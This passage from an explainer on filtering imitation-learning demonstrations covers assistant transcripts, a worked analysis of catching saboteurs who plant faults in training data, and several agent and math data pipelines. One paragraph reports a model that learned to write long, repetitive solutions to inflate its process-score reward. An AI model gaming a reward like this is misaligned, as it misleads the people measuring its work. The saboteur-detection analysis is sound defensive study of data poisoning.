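- The assistant spoke its private reasoning aloud. This made up 17.9% of the spoken segments in the training data.
- It completed tasks incorrectly. In the training data, 39% of the trajectories were simply wrong.
- It talked over the user, with a median of 114 words before the user had finished.

Li and Shi then filtered whole trajectories. They sampled four for each task and kept only those that passed every check, including those for a correct answer, no reasoning aloud and at most 120 words before the user finished. In the first round, 221 of 1,320 trajectories passed. After two rounds of filtering and training, the share of trajectories with reasoning aloud fell from 61% to 26%, and correctness on the training tasks rose from 64% to 74%.

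The trajectory filter hardly reduced talking over the user, as the median fell only from 101 words to 97. The limit of 120 words was too high, but a complete ban would have rejected 755 of 762 otherwise acceptable trajectories. Filtering by trajectory does little to remove a habit that nearly every trajectory shares. For example, if all of a company's developers rewrite whole pages, the company needs new demonstrations.

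The filter also made the assistant search less, because its checks favoured brevity. On questions that required several searches, the typical number fell from five to one or two, and accuracy fell from 68% to 40%. Choosing more thorough trajectories for those questions, and including more of them, raised accuracy to 60%. A company that prefers short repairs could similarly lose the long investigations that hard faults need.

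### Sabotage

Suppose a saboteur has made 100 repairs, each with a 5% chance of containing a planted fault, so about five contain one. A reviewer catches half of the planted faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest repairs. For simplicity, the calculation ignores false alarms on saboteurs' repairs.

If the company removes only the flagged repairs, half of the plants stay in the data. It could instead exclude everyone with at least one flag. The chance that a given repair contains a plant and the reviewer catches it is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, so the chance that a saboteur gets through all 100 repairs without a flag is:

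0.975¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.080

The rule therefore excludes about 92% of saboteurs. Those it misses have an average of 2.56 plants each (100 × 0.025/0.975), so about 4% of all plants stay in the data (0.080 × 2.56/5). But an honest person has a 9.5% chance of getting at least one flag (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), so the rule also excludes almost a tenth of the company's honest staff.

Requiring two flags protects most of them. The chance that a saboteur gets exactly one flag is 100 × 0.025 × 0.975⁹⁹ ≈ 0.204, so the rule excludes 1 − 0.080 − 0.204, or about 72%, of saboteurs. For an honest person, the chance of two or more flags is 1 − 0.9048 − 0.0906, or about 0.5%.

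| Rule | Saboteurs excluded | Plants left | Honest people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove flagged repairs only | None | 50% | None |
| Exclude anyone with one flag | 92% | 4% | 9.5% |
| Exclude anyone with two flags, and remove all other flagged repairs | 72% | 14% | 0.5% |

Excluding people works better against sabotage because catching one planted fault is evidence about the rest of that person's work. If one person in 100 is a saboteur, a randomly chosen repair that passed review has about a one in 4,000 chance of containing a planted fault. If the repair is by a known saboteur, the chance is about one in 39. A saboteur's intention to do harm carries over from one repair to the next, whereas running a command in the wrong folder once is weak evidence about the next repair. The same reasoning applies to staff who cut corners, if the company catches them through an independent audit.

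But a flag doesn't prove sabotage. Among 1,000 people with ten saboteurs, the one-flag rule excludes about nine saboteurs and 94 honest people, while the two-flag rule excludes about seven saboteurs and five honest people. It may be better to have an expert examine each flagged repair before excluding anyone. The reviewer would flag only about 124 of the 100,000 repairs, so the company could afford this. If the expert can reliably tell sabotage from false alarms, the company can exclude 92% of the saboteurs and almost no honest people.

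The number of flags required should also depend on how much work someone has done. After 1,000 repairs, an honest person has a 63% chance of having been wrongly flagged at least once. A saboteur would have about 25 flags by then, so a threshold of seven would separate the two groups almost perfectly.

These figures assume that the reviewer misses each plant independently, which is optimistic. Suppose half of the saboteurs use a trick that the reviewer always catches and the other half use one that it never catches. The reviewer still catches half of all plants, but excluding everyone it flags now leaves half of the plants in the data, no better than removing only the flagged repairs. A saboteur who plants a fault in 1% of repairs instead of 5% is also hard to catch, with a 61% chance of getting through 100 repairs without a flag.

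### Combining units

Since real data contain several kinds of fault, developers often use more than one filter. *OpenCUA* used two on human demonstrations of computer use. People graded every task as rejected, ok, good or excellent, based on how clear its goal was and how varied and complex it was. An AI reviewer then marked incorrect or redundant steps, which were ignored during training. Neither filter would be much use against a saboteur, who can choose a clear and complex goal and carry out every step as intended.

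Other pipelines use AI-generated data. Geng, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *WebWatcher*, trained an agent to answer questions about images by searching the web and using other tools. They had GPT-4o produce the trajectories, then filtered them in three stages:

1. They kept only trajectories with the correct final answer, which removed failures.
2. GPT-4o checked every step and they discarded the whole trajectory if it found invented content, a contradiction or an unjustified use of a tool. This was meant to catch correct answers that came from lucky guesses.
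3. They removed trajectories with fewer than three uses of a tool, to exclude shortcuts.

The final training set had 8,000 trajectories. The second stage checks each step but discards the whole trajectory if any step fails. This makes sense for lucky guesses, because the steps after an invented fact depend on it, and masking only the invention would leave the imitator to learn from reasoning with no basis. But when the faults are slips, the rule discards a lot of good data. If a reviewer rejects 5% of steps at random, only 36% of 20-step trajectories survive. GPT-4o was also checking its own work, so it may have missed errors that it was prone to making.

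The third stage is biased against short demonstrations, which Li and Shi prefer. Applied to human repairs, it would remove a developer who finds and fixes a simple fault in two commands.

Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, filtered AI-generated mathematics solutions by a process score and by whether the answer was correct. One model rated each step, and the average rating was the process score. The method keeps correct answers with high process scores and, in one version, incorrect answers with low ones. It drops solutions where the two measures conflict.

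Keeping bad solutions makes sense because the method selects data for reinforcement learning, which also learns from failures. But a wrong answer with mostly sound steps could teach the model to avoid sound steps. An imitator would copy the failures, so only the rule for correct answers suits filtering demonstrations. Ye and colleagues also tested their filter with a training method that learns only from correct answers, and the filter raised the average score from 37.75 to 39.29.

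In a sample of 2,000 solutions, an AI judge found flawed reasoning in 26.28% of those with correct answers. Dropping the half of those solutions with the lowest process scores removed 65.88% of the flawed ones, compared with about 50% if half had been dropped at random. Flawed solutions still made up about 18% of what remained, perhaps partly because an average can hide a single fatal step among many good ones.

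The researchers also tried adding the process score directly to the reward. The model learned to write long, repetitive solutions that raised its average rating. Its accuracy on one set of benchmarks was 47.3%, compared with 49.9% without the process score and 51.7% with the filter. In this case, using an imperfect score to select data was safer than training the model to maximize it.

### Why the order matters

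AlphaStar's developers kept only winning games, but they could still tell strong players from weak ones because they used ratings from Blizzard, the game's publisher. Those ratings did not depend on which games the developers kept. If they had instead calculated each player's win rate from the games they kept, every player would have scored 100%.

The same would happen at the software company, where 450 of Ann's 500 repairs passed and 150 of Ben's did. If the company drops the failures first, Ann's record becomes 450 out of 450 and Ben's 150 out of 150, which hides that Ben fails more often. For the same reason, the company should count each person's flags before it removes the flagged repairs. Otherwise, the saboteurs it has caught will have no flags on their records.

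Reviewing only the repairs that pass the tests saves money but has a similar drawback. Suppose 40% of plants break a test. If the company reviews all repairs, excludes everyone with a flagged repair and then drops the failures, about 2.4% of plants remain. If it drops the failures first and reviews the rest, it has fewer chances to catch each saboteur, and about 6.7% remain.

The company should therefore calculate every signal from the raw records before removing anything. If the thresholds are fixed, the order of removal then doesn't matter. For example, selecting players above 6200 first and wins second leaves the same games as selecting in the reverse order.

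With a relative threshold, however, the order of the filters matters. Suppose the company wants the fastest half of Ann's repairs and none of Ben's. If it excludes Ben first, it keeps 250 of hers. But if Ben rushes, the fastest 500 of all 1,000 repairs might include 400 of his and only 100 of Ann's. Excluding Ben afterwards would then leave the fastest fifth of Ann's repairs instead of the fastest half.
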